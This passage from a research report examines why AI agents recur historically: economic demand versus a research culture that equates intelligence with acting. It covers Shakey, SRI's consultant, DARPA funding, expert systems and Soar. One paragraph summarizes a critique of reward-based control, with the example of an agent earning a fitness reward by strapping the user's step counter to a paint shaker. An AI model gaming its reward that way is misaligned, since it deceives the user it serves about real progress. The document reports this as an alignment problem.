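There is good evidence that definitions influence benchmarks. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness turned the universal measure into a practical test by running agents in a sample of randomly generated environments. Two years later, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games that they described as an evaluation platform for general agents. But ImageNet, probably the most influential benchmark of that period, tested how well programs labeled photographs, and its creators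 didn't need a theory of agency to build it.

The evidence on prestige is mixed. The Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, went to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun in 2018 for work on deep neural networks, and to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in 2024 for reinforcement learning. So a researcher could reach the top of the field with or without working on agents, though a few prizes are weak evidence about ordinary careers. A proper test would compare the jobs, grants and citations of people who worked on agents with those of similar people who worked on prediction.

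The best evidence for the final step is what the builders have written. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, published *Reward is enough* (2021) with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward for an agent acting in its environment. A squirrel that only needs to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, move well enough to collect them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and perhaps mislead other squirrels. On this view, perception, memory and social intelligence need no separate explanations, because a single goal in a rich enough world requires all of them. They argue that prediction alone isn't enough because it provides no principle for choosing actions.

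The four researchers say very little about the resources a reward-maximizing agent would need. They don't guarantee how quickly it would learn, and evolution took a very long time to produce the squirrel. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute, since for almost any ability one can imagine an environment that rewards it. But it is about as clear a statement of belief as one could want in support of the research-culture explanation.

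Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they predict agents that gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Rewards could come from things the world already measures, such as costs, exam results or energy consumption. They still mention an argument that one such signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but they concede that a system pursuing a single signal doesn't look like a general-purpose AI that people can steer. They propose letting users shape the reward. An agent helping someone get fit might have a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the mixture over time.

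*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply, accepts the original paper's forecast about reinforcement learning but rejects its plan for control. For example, an agent could earn the fitness reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Unlike the squirrel, the agents in the original plan serve users with goals of their own, so by 2025 the people who express the research-culture view most clearly were also thinking about what users want from a product.

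*Reward is enough* also appeared five years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so its authors may have drawn their conclusion from that success. In other cases the belief clearly came first. Newell published his theory of rational, knowing agents before he and his colleagues developed Soar, and Legg developed his measure of intelligence before he co-founded his company. That order is consistent with the belief leading to the work, but someone drawn to building agents might well also be drawn to defining intelligence in terms of agents.

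Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, gives a rare first-hand account of how the belief can direct someone's work. When he entered AI safety, he writes, everything he read assumed that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, so he worked on how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour. Authors seldom stated the assumption, which made it hard to question, and he struggled to imagine another way to think about the problem.

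In the discussion below Shah's essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, adds a practical reason why the assumption might last. Researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, and anyone who wants an alternative has to start almost from scratch. Shah agrees that the biggest drawback of the alternatives is that they are hard to think about clearly. This gives young researchers a good reason, unrelated to demand, to stay with agents. However, Shah was trying to make agents safe, so his account is better evidence about which questions people study than about which systems they build.

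### Researchers who define intelligence differently

The agent definition has always had critics within AI. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the rational-agent model is implicitly anthropomorphic. People began with a picture of a human mind and removed the body and the emotions, but kept the idea of a single lasting individual that learns from its own life and acts for its own ends. Animals have to be like that because each one has to survive, but software doesn't have to be. Engineers can train a system in one place, run thousands of copies elsewhere, and give each copy one limited job.

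Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. Shah's example is a planner that produces a plan within an hour and a separate program that carries out the next step for an hour, then leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. None of the parts has a long-term goal, but if the steps follow one another without anyone approving them, the collection is an agent in the sense used here. Drexler's criticism is therefore a strong argument against the claim that general intelligence must take the form of a single goal-seeking individual, but a weaker basis for predicting that people will stop building systems that act. He himself expects services to include agents with limited tasks.

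François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a misleading measure because developers can reach almost any level of it at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Russell and Norvig raised a similar worry in 1995. They wrote that if a clockmaker somehow knew a customer would fly to Australia and set the clock to adjust itself on the right day, the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker.

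Chollet's definition of intelligence also led directly to a test, which he published alongside it. In the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the grid that completes another pair. This doesn't require a long series of actions, and a system that could do it after little training would be highly intelligent by Chollet's standard even if it never did anything else. Anyone who argues that agents recur because of how "the field" defines intelligence therefore has to explain why builders followed a definition that favours agents rather than Chollet's or Drexler's.

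In the standard textbook, *What Is AI?* now calls the book's own model probably wrong for the long run, because it assumes that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective. A self-driving car with safety as its only goal, for example, would never leave the garage. One response is to build a system that is uncertain about its objective and learns it from people. Shah considers such systems only partly goal-directed, since the goal belongs to someone else, but they still choose actions. The textbook's criticism is therefore about how people specify the goal, and acting remains central to its account of AI.

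Shah goes further than the textbook and denies that intelligence requires goals. A program can choose actions without searching for the ones that best serve some objective, and no theorem about rational choice proves that an intelligent system must have preferences. Although he rejects the definition, he thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency.

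### The long success of supervised learning

From 1995 onwards, students learned from the standard textbook that AI was about agents. Yet for most of the next twenty-five years, the field's largest successes were systems that classified, ranked or translated, which is the most serious evidence against the research-culture explanation. University researchers, not just companies, were interested in such tools. They competed to label photographs and parse sentences, and published huge numbers of papers about it. As late as 2025, the reply to Silver and Sutton described work on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents as a lonely pursuit. Its author guessed that more than 90% of AI safety researchers were concentrating on language models, like the rest of the field.

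By the textbook's definition, a classifier is an agent too, since its label is an action. But this doesn't help defend the explanation, because a definition that counts labelling photographs as building agents can't explain why some researchers moved on to systems that act without approval.

A better defence is that researchers wanted agents all along but didn't know how to make good ones. A robot has to recognise a door before it can go through it, so years of work on recognising objects might have been preparation. This is partly right, since the network DeepMind used to play Atari games was of a type that other researchers had developed for images. But many people who worked on image recognition or translation had no interest in robots or games, and thought their own problems were worth solving for their own sake. The defence also implies that technical progress determines when waves of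 agents happen, while the definition gives research only a general direction.

A weaker version of the explanation is that an agent wave can start with several groups of researchers rather than a majority. The communities around planning, robotics and reinforcement learning kept building systems that act while most of their colleagues worked on something else, so supervised learning's success doesn't contradict this version. But a definition shared by the whole field then can't be what produces agents, because the people who built photograph classifiers had often learned from the same textbook as the people who built game players. Something narrower must distinguish the second group, such as the beliefs of a particular laboratory's founders or the interests of its funders.

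## What would each explanation predict about timing and funding?

A lab founder who believes that intelligence means acting could build the same agent as a company that wants to save on wages. Since the agent would be the same either way, the source of the funding and the order of events might show which motive produced it.

If agents recur because they are worth more than tools, customers should start paying for them as they approach the reliability threshold, or investors should fund them earlier because they expect customers to pay. When agents don't work well enough, their builders should return to tools. That change is often easy, because the same calculation can be used to recommend an action or to take it.

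Investment can arrive long before reliability without contradicting the economic explanation, because investors pay for what a system may do in five years, while customers pay for what it does now. But the explanation still requires that investors had some reason to expect reliable agents and willing buyers, and it predicts that they will leave when that reason disappears.

If agents recur because of research culture, they should appear before anyone wants to buy them. The money should come from patrons who don't plan to sell the results, such as governments and foundations, or from profits a company makes in another business. Researchers should also keep the goal of building agents when funding moves elsewhere. A group that dropped robots for advice software as soon as the grants changed, and never went back, would be evidence against this explanation.

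### The trouble with "demand"

Economists have had much the same argument about innovation in general. "Demand pull" is the view that inventors respond to what buyers want, while "technology push" is the view that advances in science and engineering come first and firms then find uses for them. By the late 1970s, several empirical studies seemed to support demand pull.

In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed eight of the most frequently cited studies and rejected that conclusion. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), they objected mainly that every study confused market demand with human wants, which are unlimited. Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, under which a study must show that a firm's demand curve shifted, meaning that customers became willing to buy more at a given price than before.

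Agents fail the stricter test much more easily than the loose one. People have always wanted someone else to do their chores, so by the loose definition there was demand for agents in every decade, even when nobody was building them. A shift in demand would be, for example, a rise in clerical wages that made insurers willing to pay more for software that processes claims. Historians will rarely have the data to draw a demand curve, but they can look for signed contracts, sales and renewals.

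One of the best-known demand-pull studies, by Myers and Marquis, shows how much the results depend on how demand is defined. They traced 45% of successful innovations mainly to market factors, 30% to manufacturing factors and 21% to someone noticing a technical opportunity. They then added the first two figures and classified three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. Members of another group, led by Langrish, gave each other the same facts about an innovation and disagreed about where it had come from.

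Starting from successful products causes a further bias. Chidamber and Kon call it close to a tautology that successful innovators pay attention to users, since companies that ignore users are unlikely to succeed. They also describe Casey's study of high-fructose corn syrup, which used scientific journals and industry data from 1932 to 1972. The syrup was very profitable, but Casey traced it to medical research on cell metabolism. Anyone starting from the sales figures would have found plenty of demand and missed that origin.

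According to AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a reader's summary of Mowery and Rosenberg's paper, they considered demand necessary but not sufficient for innovation, and objected that much of the research was about the spread of inventions instead of invention itself. Likewise, explaining why some agents sold may not help explain why anyone built the first ones.

Demand-pull predictions about timing can fail. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, examined wind power, where government policy created a market worth billions of dollars. If demand drove invention, the number of important inventions should have risen, but filings of highly cited patents fell steeply just as the market grew.

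Guerzoni (2010), in *The impact of market size and users' sophistication on innovation*, tried to answer the 1979 criticism with a formal model in which demand consists of the number of customers and how precisely they know what they want. That precision affects whether they can tell a firm anything useful. Nearly everyone would like a personal assistant, but a claims department that can list the forms it needs processed and the errors it can tolerate tells a developer much more about what to build.

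In Guerzoni's model, a firm introduces a better product only if the market is above a minimum size, and that minimum falls when technology makes innovation easier. So a company might start building agents right after a technical advance even if customer demand hasn't changed. Researchers would start then too, because the advance would let them try building them. A wave of agents that follows a new technique is consistent with both explanations, and its timing helps distinguish them only when considered alongside buyer demand and the agents' reliability.

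### Expected payoffs

Suppose a company spends $10 million on an agent that nobody buys. A defender of the economic explanation can say that the project had a 2% chance of earning $1 billion, so it was worth $20 million on average and the company was right to try. If the chance was really 0.02%, the project was worth $200,000 and the company was foolish or had other motives. We can't tell from one failed project which probability was correct.

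The failure doesn't refute the economic explanation either. Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that most attempts at innovation fail, so losing money on an agent is poor evidence that nobody expected a profit. But if every failure can be called a reasonable gamble in hindsight, "expected payoff" can explain any investment, which makes it useless as an explanation.

The remedy is to count only expectations documented at the time, in a proposal, contract, business plan or budget request. The document should name a use and a likely buyer, and preferably a date or a sum of money. A prediction that intelligent machines will transform industry is too vague to count. The same rule applies to the research-culture explanation. A memoir in which a researcher recalls always dreaming of building a mind is weak evidence, while a grant proposal that described that dream before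 any success is much better.

Documents from the time are biased because people write proposals to suit whoever has the money. A roboticist who only wants to study intelligence may promise a navy a mine-hunter, and a founder may promise investors revenue without much belief in it. These documents are good evidence of the funder's motives but weaker evidence of the builder's. Where no document survives, we have to treat the motive as unknown, since the lack of a business plan doesn't prove that the builders were idealists.

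### Five questions for every wave

The two explanations lead to different answers to these five questions:

| Question | If agents are worth more | If researchers equate intelligence with acting |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Customers, or investors who expected customers | Research patrons, or a company with a surplus |
| What did the builders promise them? | Savings or sales from a particular use | Knowledge, or progress towards general intelligence |
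| Did paying users exist? | Yes, or investors had good reason to expect them | No, and the work went ahead anyway |
| How reliable were the systems? | Near the threshold when customers paid, or improving towards it when investors did | Often far below it |
| What did the builders do when funding changed? | Followed the money, if necessary back to tools | Kept agent aims and looked for other money |

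The third question needs a time limit. Chidamber and Kon cite a finding by Utterback that eight to fifteen years passed between the information that prompted an innovation and its first use. Over a gap that long, almost any research project could be credited with later customers nobody had in mind. Free downloads and pilot projects don't count as paying users, and neither do subscribers who buy a product for its advice and ignore the part that acts.

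Reliability has to be measured as the success rate on the buyer's task. A demonstration in a tidy room or on a chosen website may be a poor guide to that rate. The reliability threshold also varies from task to task, so a single average for a whole wave would mean little.

The fifth question is the best guide to what builders wanted, but its answer is easy to misread. A robotics group that loses its grant may stop building robots because it can't afford them. Managers in financial trouble also tend to cut projects with distant markets first, as Chidamber and Kon note, so a cancelled agent project may reflect the manager's priorities rather than the researchers' beliefs. It is more useful to look at what the researchers did when they next had a choice, in their unfunded papers, next proposal or next job.

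The answers can also depend on whether one looks at a single firm or a whole industry. Mowery and Rosenberg warned that what is true of one may not be true of the other. A start-up may build an agent purely because customers asked for one, using methods that exist only because patrons supported a small group of enthusiasts for thirty years. The economic explanation would then account for the start-up's decision but only partly explain the broader wave of agents.

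### What others have listed as reasons

Chan and colleagues expand their brief remark about incentives into a list of factors. Agents are economically attractive because they need less human labour and may find solutions that people wouldn't have thought of. There is also military pressure, since an armed force that adopts faster-acting systems may push its adversaries to do the same. The next factor, scientific curiosity and prestige, is the closest to the research-culture explanation. They quote Richard Sutton, who called the creation of beings far more intelligent than people "a great and glorious goal", and Geoffrey Hinton, who said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

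Weak regulation, also on the list, lets people build agents but doesn't give them a reason to, so it could help explain why a wave wasn't stopped but not why it began. The last factor is emergent agency, the possibility that systems become more agentic as a side effect of getting more capable.

Chan and colleagues don't rank these factors. They conclude only that together they make increasingly agentic systems more likely. That is enough for a paper about anticipating harm, because the harm would be much the same whichever factor dominated.

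Shah also made a list, in another essay, though his subject was goal-directed systems and not agents in general. A system that copies what a person would do, for instance, can act without approval and still have no goal of its own. His reasons for expecting goal-directed systems were these:

- People have goals, and if an AI system is much more intelligent than its user, it is probably best to delegate most decisions to it.
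- Pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for a system to outperform people, as AlphaGo did with a move that no expert expected.
- Reinforcement learning looked to him like the likeliest route to superhuman performance, and its stated aim is a system that maximizes reward.
- The only generally intelligent beings so far, humans and perhaps some animals, seem to have goals.
- Observers can predict roughly where a goal-directed system will end up, even if they can't predict each step.

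Shah had doubts about all of them. He thought delegation could work without long-term goals, for instance if a person decided each morning what the system should do that day. Such a system would still count as an agent in this report. Humans and animals are a tiny sample, and all are products of evolution. He found the argument from prediction baffling, because being able to foresee a catastrophe seemed a strange reason to build the system that would cause it.

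Shah concluded that people would build goal-directed systems by default, both because it is easy to phrase what we want as goals and because reinforcement-learning researchers are explicitly trying to build such systems. The first reason is close to the economic explanation and the second to research culture. Shah weighed each reason separately and didn't say which matters more.

### Causes that could mislead the test

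The most serious complication is sponsor demand, meaning what a state or military funder wants built, as distinct from what customers buy. A defence ministry that funds a laboratory may want to use the agent itself, for speed or to keep soldiers out of danger, and may not care how anyone defines intelligence. But because the ministry has no customers, it looks like a patron on the first question, and the wave seems to support the research-culture explanation.

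The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to find out who first asked for an agent. If a ministry requested a self-driving vehicle and researchers from other fields applied for the money, sponsor demand is the better explanation. If researchers proposed an agent and the ministry attached few conditions, the research-culture explanation is stronger. In many cases the sponsor and the researchers will each have adjusted their wording to suit the other, and these cases should count as mixed. A large budget doesn't show which explanation is right, since the wind-power market Nemet studied had plenty of state support and the important inventions still didn't follow.

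The other major rival explanation is that highly capable systems may need agency. If so, a company that wants the best product and a laboratory that wants the best science will both end up building agents, and the main reason won't be saved wages or a definition of intelligence. This is a stronger form of Gwern's capability claim. Shah was unsure about it because training an artificial chief executive by reinforcement learning alone would mean letting it run company after company, which would take far too long. He suspected that developers would need some other method, perhaps one that doesn't produce a goal-directed system.

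If this rival explanation is right, groups that set out to build tools should find that they have to let their systems act or fall behind groups that do. If tool builders match agent builders on the same tasks at the same time, capability can't be what drives the shift. Emergent agency is a weaker rival, at least for language models, because a model that can plan still can't book a flight until someone decides to connect it to a booking site, and that decision still needs explaining.

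Prestige and excitement can also make the two explanations harder to tell apart. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies may build impressive agents partly to attract scientists in a competitive job market. The company's motive is then commercial, but the plan works only because scientists admire agents, so both explanations are partly right. They also accept that frequent failures are a reason not to deploy agents, but expect hype and heavy investment to outweigh it. If they are right, investors could copy one another and fund agents before the technology is reliable. Investors' papers from the time might then contain many references to competitors but no estimate of who would buy the product.

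## Who paid for Shakey, and what did its builders do when the money changed?

The US Defense Department paid for Shakey, with some support from NASA, but the idea came from the laboratory. In November 1963 Charles Rosen, who led neural-network research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton" that would combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with the reasoning programs that other laboratories were writing. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes how Rosen's group then made the first of many trips to the Pentagon to seek funding for the robot from its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). Nils Nilsson belonged to the group, so his book is an insider's history, but DARPA's own short account, *Shakey the Robot*, also credits Rosen with the proposal.

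### From a memo to a contract

In April 1964 the group sent its first proposal to the office in charge of all Defense Department research. The group promised machines that would perform "tasks that are presently considered to require human intelligence", a goal that could have suited any sponsor. That November Ivan Sutherland, who ran ARPA's computing office, issued a work statement with the goals of a research programme on automata.

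By 1965, SRI was promising a machine for military use. *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance* (1965) reused SRI's earlier sentence almost unchanged, but replaced "tasks" with "reconnaissance missions". The long-range goal was a machine that, sometime between 1970 and 1980, could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment.

The final version is dated 22 December 1965 and answers a request that the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center had made eight days earlier. Drafts go back to January, so the request was probably a formality. The change of wording came after months of talks with the Pentagon, and either side could have suggested it.

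The contract started on 17 March 1966, and the Rome centre administered it for ARPA. Nilsson calls the award rather large for its time, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, puts it at $750,000. That figure comes from a much later article and may not cover the whole project, since *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) lists two contracts monitored by the Air Force and a third from NASA.

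### Reconnaissance or a test bed?

Peter Hart, who joined the project soon after finishing his doctorate, gives a different motive in *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues. He writes that SRI offered the Pentagon automata for reconnaissance, but the idea that inspired Rosen was a test bed that would join all the subfields of AI in one system for the first time, including reasoning, planning, learning, vision, language and even speech.

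Hart was looking back about fifty years, but documents from the time support him. In the 1965 proposal, SRI also promised to coordinate scattered research on pattern recognition, learning and goal-seeking systems. Rosen described Shakey as "a test bed for research in machine intelligence" in his 1970 paper, which named ARPA as a sponsor. ARPA must have known it was paying for more than a mechanical scout.

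ARPA's computing office gave AI researchers a lot of freedom in those years. J. C. R. Licklider, who set it up in 1962, thought the leading researchers should have enough money for big projects. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Nilsson quotes, writes that Licklider asked John McCarthy what he wanted for his Stanford laboratory and gave it to him. McCarthy, however, remembered sending in a proposal and getting a small contract. Companies were less interested. An internal IBM report from about 1960 opposed broad support for AI, and Nilsson suggests that IBM may have preferred to present computers as helping people rather than replacing them.

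Even so, reconnaissance was more than a pretext. Rosen wanted machines to replace people in places that were hostile or too remote for good communication, and in jobs that needed very fast and tireless responses. Distance makes remote control difficult. In the early 1960s, James Adams, a graduate student at Stanford, drove a cart remotely with a delay of about two and a half seconds, the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return, and found that he couldn't control it reliably above 0.2 miles per hour. With a delay like that, an agent could be worth far more than the wages it saves.

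The military also had more immediate uses in mind for the robot. A visiting general asked the team whether they could mount a 36-inch blade on Shakey. The case is therefore mixed, but it favours the research-culture explanation because the researchers asked for a robot first.

### How Shakey worked

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a laser range finder and whisker-like bump detectors. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. A radio link connected it to a large computer that ran most of its software.

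Shakey took a picture of its surroundings, and programs divided the image into regions of similar brightness and fitted straight lines to the edges. SRI had put dark baseboards along the light walls so that the programs could detect where the floor ended. Shakey estimated its position by counting wheel turns. The errors accumulated, so it sometimes looked for a landmark, such as the corner of a room, to correct the estimate. The computer stored the results in a map and in a list of nearly two hundred logical statements, for example that a certain box was pushable or that a doorway joined two rooms.

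The first planning program, QA3, tried to prove from these statements that some series of actions would reach the goal. The researchers had to specify everything an action left unchanged as well as everything it changed. If Shakey pushed one box, for example, QA3 had to prove that the other boxes stayed where they were. Plans much longer than two or three steps exhausted the computer's memory.

Richard Fikes and Nilsson replaced QA3 in about 1970 with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. STRIPS assumes that an action changes nothing except what its description lists. Each description has three parts:

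- preconditions, which must be true before Shakey can take the action
- a delete list of statements that may no longer be true afterwards
- an add list of statements that become true

STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Suppose Shakey has to push a box to the far wall of the next room. STRIPS looks for an action with "the box is at the far wall" on its add list, and finds pushing. Shakey has to be beside the box to push it, so getting there becomes a new goal. To reach the box, Shakey must be in the same room, and to enter that room it must go to the doorway. Shakey can do that from where it is, so the plan is complete. Shakey will go to the doorway, go through it, go to the box, and push it to the far wall.

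Plans for a physical robot often go wrong, and Shakey had two ways to recover. One was built into its simpler actions, which were tables of conditions, each paired with something to do. To get through a door, for example, the program first checked whether Shakey was directly in front of an open door. If so, Shakey drove through. If it was only near the open door, it lined up with it, and if the program didn't know whether the door was open, Shakey took a picture. After each step the program went back to the top of the table, so Shakey kept trying when a step failed.

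A second program, PLANEX, supervised the whole plan. It tracked what each step required and should achieve, so it could detect a failure and replan from that point, reusing as much of the old plan as possible. In one experiment, after someone typed in the goal, the researchers arranged for Shakey to meet an unexpected obstacle. Shakey took a different route to the right room and carried on with the job without anyone approving the steps.

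### How far it was from practical use

STRIPS typically needed about two minutes to plan six or so actions. That might be acceptable on a long mission, but Shakey also depended on an environment SRI had built for it, a few rooms of large, specially painted blocks where nothing else moved. Even there, it could mistake shadows and reflections for obstacles, and it couldn't accept a second task until it had finished the first.

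The first complete version, from late 1969, was unreliable even there. In its hardest task, Shakey had to push a ramp up to a platform, drive up it and push a box off. Rosen reported that it failed "quite often" because it misjudged where things were, its wheels slipped or it pushed badly, and it didn't check whether each step had worked. By the end of 1971 the team had replaced nearly all the software, and PLANEX did check each step. But Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, estimated that Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total, according to Kuipers and colleagues.

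The Computer History Museum's page *Shakey* describes the robot, which is in its collection, as "not a practical tool". But Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine claimed that, with very little change, Shakey could work in warehouses and libraries and on assembly lines. Hart thought Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

Progress elsewhere suggests that a few more years of funding wouldn't have been enough. In 1979 Hans Moravec got a later version of the Stanford cart to cross a cluttered room by itself. It moved one metre every 10 to 15 minutes, needed about five hours for a 20-metre course, and failed some trials.

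### DARPA turns to applications

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research unless it had a clear, direct link to a specific military purpose. SRI had ambitious plans for Shakey, but DARPA declined to fund them, and the project ended in 1972. Nilsson calls basic research on robots a casualty of DARPA's new emphasis on applications. Hart also blames the change in funding and says the team still had plenty of ideas. According to Raphael's *The Thinking Computer* (1976), Shakey gave a final public demonstration in the summer of 1973.

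The amendment may not have been the direct cause. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1970s, didn't think it had forced him to drop any project. "We could always find a way to defend computer science," he recalled. DARPA also kept funding other kinds of AI. Feigenbaum remembers it shifting money from robotics to speech understanding and systems built on expert knowledge. If he is right, DARPA moved from funding a system that acted to funding systems that interpreted or advised.

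British researchers had a similar experience. The Science Research Council asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to review AI, and he concluded that its search methods worked on toy problems but would fail on real ones. His report ended the University of Edinburgh's work on a robot called Freddy. Lighthill still supported advanced automation, so he, too, objected to robots as basic research rather than to practical machines.

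### The Computer-Based Consultant

Nilsson and his colleagues now needed a project that DARPA would consider useful and that would let them continue their research on planning and vision. They chose equipment maintenance, reasoning that the armed forces could save money on repairs and training and rely less on scarce experts. SRI's Computer-Based Consultant would talk an apprentice through a repair. Nilsson describes it as pretty much a continuation of Shakey, with a person instead of a robot carrying out the planned tasks.

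The first job was to take apart and reassemble a small air compressor. Earl Sacerdoti, a graduate student at SRI who had hoped to use his ideas on Shakey, developed the planning program, NOAH. It first produced a plan with a few broad steps, such as installing the pump, and could then break each into smaller ones. The consultant read out one step at a time. The apprentice said "OK" and did the step if she knew how, or asked "How?" to hear the details. She could also ask where a part was, and the system would point to it with a laser.

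SRI planned to follow the apprentice's progress with a camera, but the early version of the system treated a step as complete when she said it was. Checking Shakey's progress had taken sensors and a special supervising program. The consultant could work without either because a competent person was doing the task.

By February 1975, when Nilsson sent DARPA a progress report, the agency wanted much closer control. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office, asked Nilsson for a chart showing which milestones the project had reached. On 2 April Licklider warned leading AI researchers that DARPA now preferred research with a military "buyer" ready to take it over. The agency had spent more than $50 million on basic research in the area over more than a decade, and its new director, George Heilmeier, wanted to know what national defence had gained from it.

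SRI demonstrated the consultant to Licklider on 23 April, and he was impressed. But David Russell, an Army colonel who managed programmes in Licklider's office, had visited a few days earlier and had already suggested ending the project once the compressor work was done. SRI wanted to build a consultant for jeep engines next. Russell estimated the cost at $2.2 million over three years, nearly three times the reported award for Shakey, and couldn't see how to defend it as a "near-term application". Later that year he replaced Licklider and ended the project.

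The National Science Foundation paid for some of the language research to continue. DARPA moved its SRI funding to programs that answered questions about databases and programs that helped people interpret photographs. Some researchers looked for other sponsors so they could keep working on consulting systems.

### Did the researchers keep their aims?

The same kind of calculation led to action in Shakey and advice in the consultant. Under pressure to be useful, the researchers moved from an agent to a tool, which they chose because it let them continue work they had begun on the agent. Their interest in planning clearly didn't depend on what the sponsor wanted.

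However, the builders protected their research on planning and vision and gave up the part where the machine acted. After DARPA cancelled the consultant, several of them chose to work on advice systems. Hart and Richard Duda, who had worked on Shakey's vision, helped develop PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration. That is an odd choice for anyone who believes that intelligence means acting, although a robot was expensive and DARPA had stopped paying for this kind of research.

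Nilsson returned to agents in the 1990s, when he and his students developed a method of controlling robots that built on Shakey's tables of conditions and actions. Other researchers have since used the method in many robots. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the research-culture explanation, in which some researchers stay interested in agents through years of working on tools. It doesn't show that the whole group was committed to building machines that act.

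### Was Shakey simply too unreliable?

The economic explanation is simpler. Shakey was far below the reliability threshold, so a sponsor that wanted results soon had no reason to keep funding it. Even a perfect Shakey would have been a poor purchase for moving boxes around an ordinary building, because it needed a large computer to do what a person could do in a few minutes. An agent would have been worth much more on a battlefield or the Moon, but nobody could paint the obstacles there to make them easier for it to see.

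The consultant's design fits this explanation well. The apprentice took over seeing, moving and checking, which had caused the most trouble with Shakey, while the computer still did the planning. Rosen had described a similar division of labour in 1970. He expected people to break large jobs into subtasks and machines to take over more of the work as it became technically and economically feasible. If his colleagues agreed, they could build a tool in the meantime without giving up on agents.

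DARPA also cancelled the consultant, which left the action to a person, so Shakey's unreliability can't be the whole explanation. DARPA judged systems by how soon the armed forces could use them, and a tool could fail that test as easily as an agent. Russell objected that the consultant would take too long to become useful. Heilmeier also refused to continue DARPA's speech-understanding programme, which he considered basic research.

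The economic explanation also explains Shakey's end better than its beginning. SRI had promised reconnaissance machines between 1970 and 1980, so ARPA could have seen the contract as a long-term bet, and by 1972 it had good reason to think the bet was failing. But in 1966 nobody had built a robot that could perceive its surroundings, make a plan and carry it out, so ARPA had no past success rate to judge the odds by. It took the risk when it was letting AI researchers largely choose their own problems, and Rosen's group had chosen to build a robot.

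## Why did companies buy expert systems while laboratories built Soar and autonomous vehicles?

In the 1980s, Peter Hart and Richard Duda, two of Shakey's builders, founded Syntelligence, which sold expert systems to insurers and lenders. During the same decade, other researchers were developing Soar, a program meant to become generally intelligent, and the US Defense Department was paying for an eight-ton vehicle that would drive itself. All of these groups had access to much the same techniques, so their choices partly reflect what each group wanted.

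### What Digital got from XCON

Each rule in an expert system pairs certain conditions with a conclusion to draw when they hold. A program called an inference engine compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies the ones that fit, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it has an answer.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a system called XCON to check and complete orders for its VAX computers. If a customer ordered more disk drives than a cabinet could hold, for example, a rule could add a second cabinet. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University helped develop XCON from an earlier program, R1, and DEC began using it at a plant in New Hampshire in 1980.

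By 1989 XCON and DEC's related systems had about 17,500 rules. DEC estimated that together they brought it a net return of over $40 million a year, according to a paper from that year quoted by Nilsson. Incomplete orders no longer got through, and DEC stopped shipping the same parts in different arrangements.

XCON was a tool because it worked out a configuration and left people to build the computer. Its subject was also unusually easy, because the parts and the ways they fitted together were known exactly and configuring them involved almost no guesswork. Medicine was harder. INTERNIST-1, a diagnosis program, did about as well as hospital clinicians on 19 published cases, but its developers still thought it too unreliable for clinical use, even with a doctor making the final decision.

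A 1988 book listed more than 130 expert systems in use. They helped people with tasks such as finding faults in telephone cables, choosing foundation piles and applying new tax laws. Many of the companies that sold such systems later closed or changed their business, partly because customers found they could build their own.

Some of the technology did move from advice to action. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information, began using an expert system for credit analysis in 1989, and its analysts agreed with about 98.5% of the results. Later "business rule" software used the same kind of if–then rules, sometimes to answer questions and sometimes to place orders or send alerts automatically. Companies started with advice and let the software act where the rules were dependable and the action was routine, which is how agentization should happen if the economic explanation is right.

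### How Soar solved a problem

Allen Newell, whose theory of knowledge described systems by their goals and actions, started Soar in the early 1980s with his doctoral students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They set out to build a system that could work on any task, from routine jobs to very difficult open-ended problems, and learn from all of them (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987, *Soar*). They also hoped it would become the basis of a theory of human psychology.

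Soar treats every task as a search from a current state to a goal, using operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. Its rules suggest operators and express preferences among them, such as that one is better than another or that Soar should reject one. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to choose an operator. If they don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it.

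One of their examples is the eight puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty space:

| | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Middle row | 1 6 4 | 8 _ 4 |
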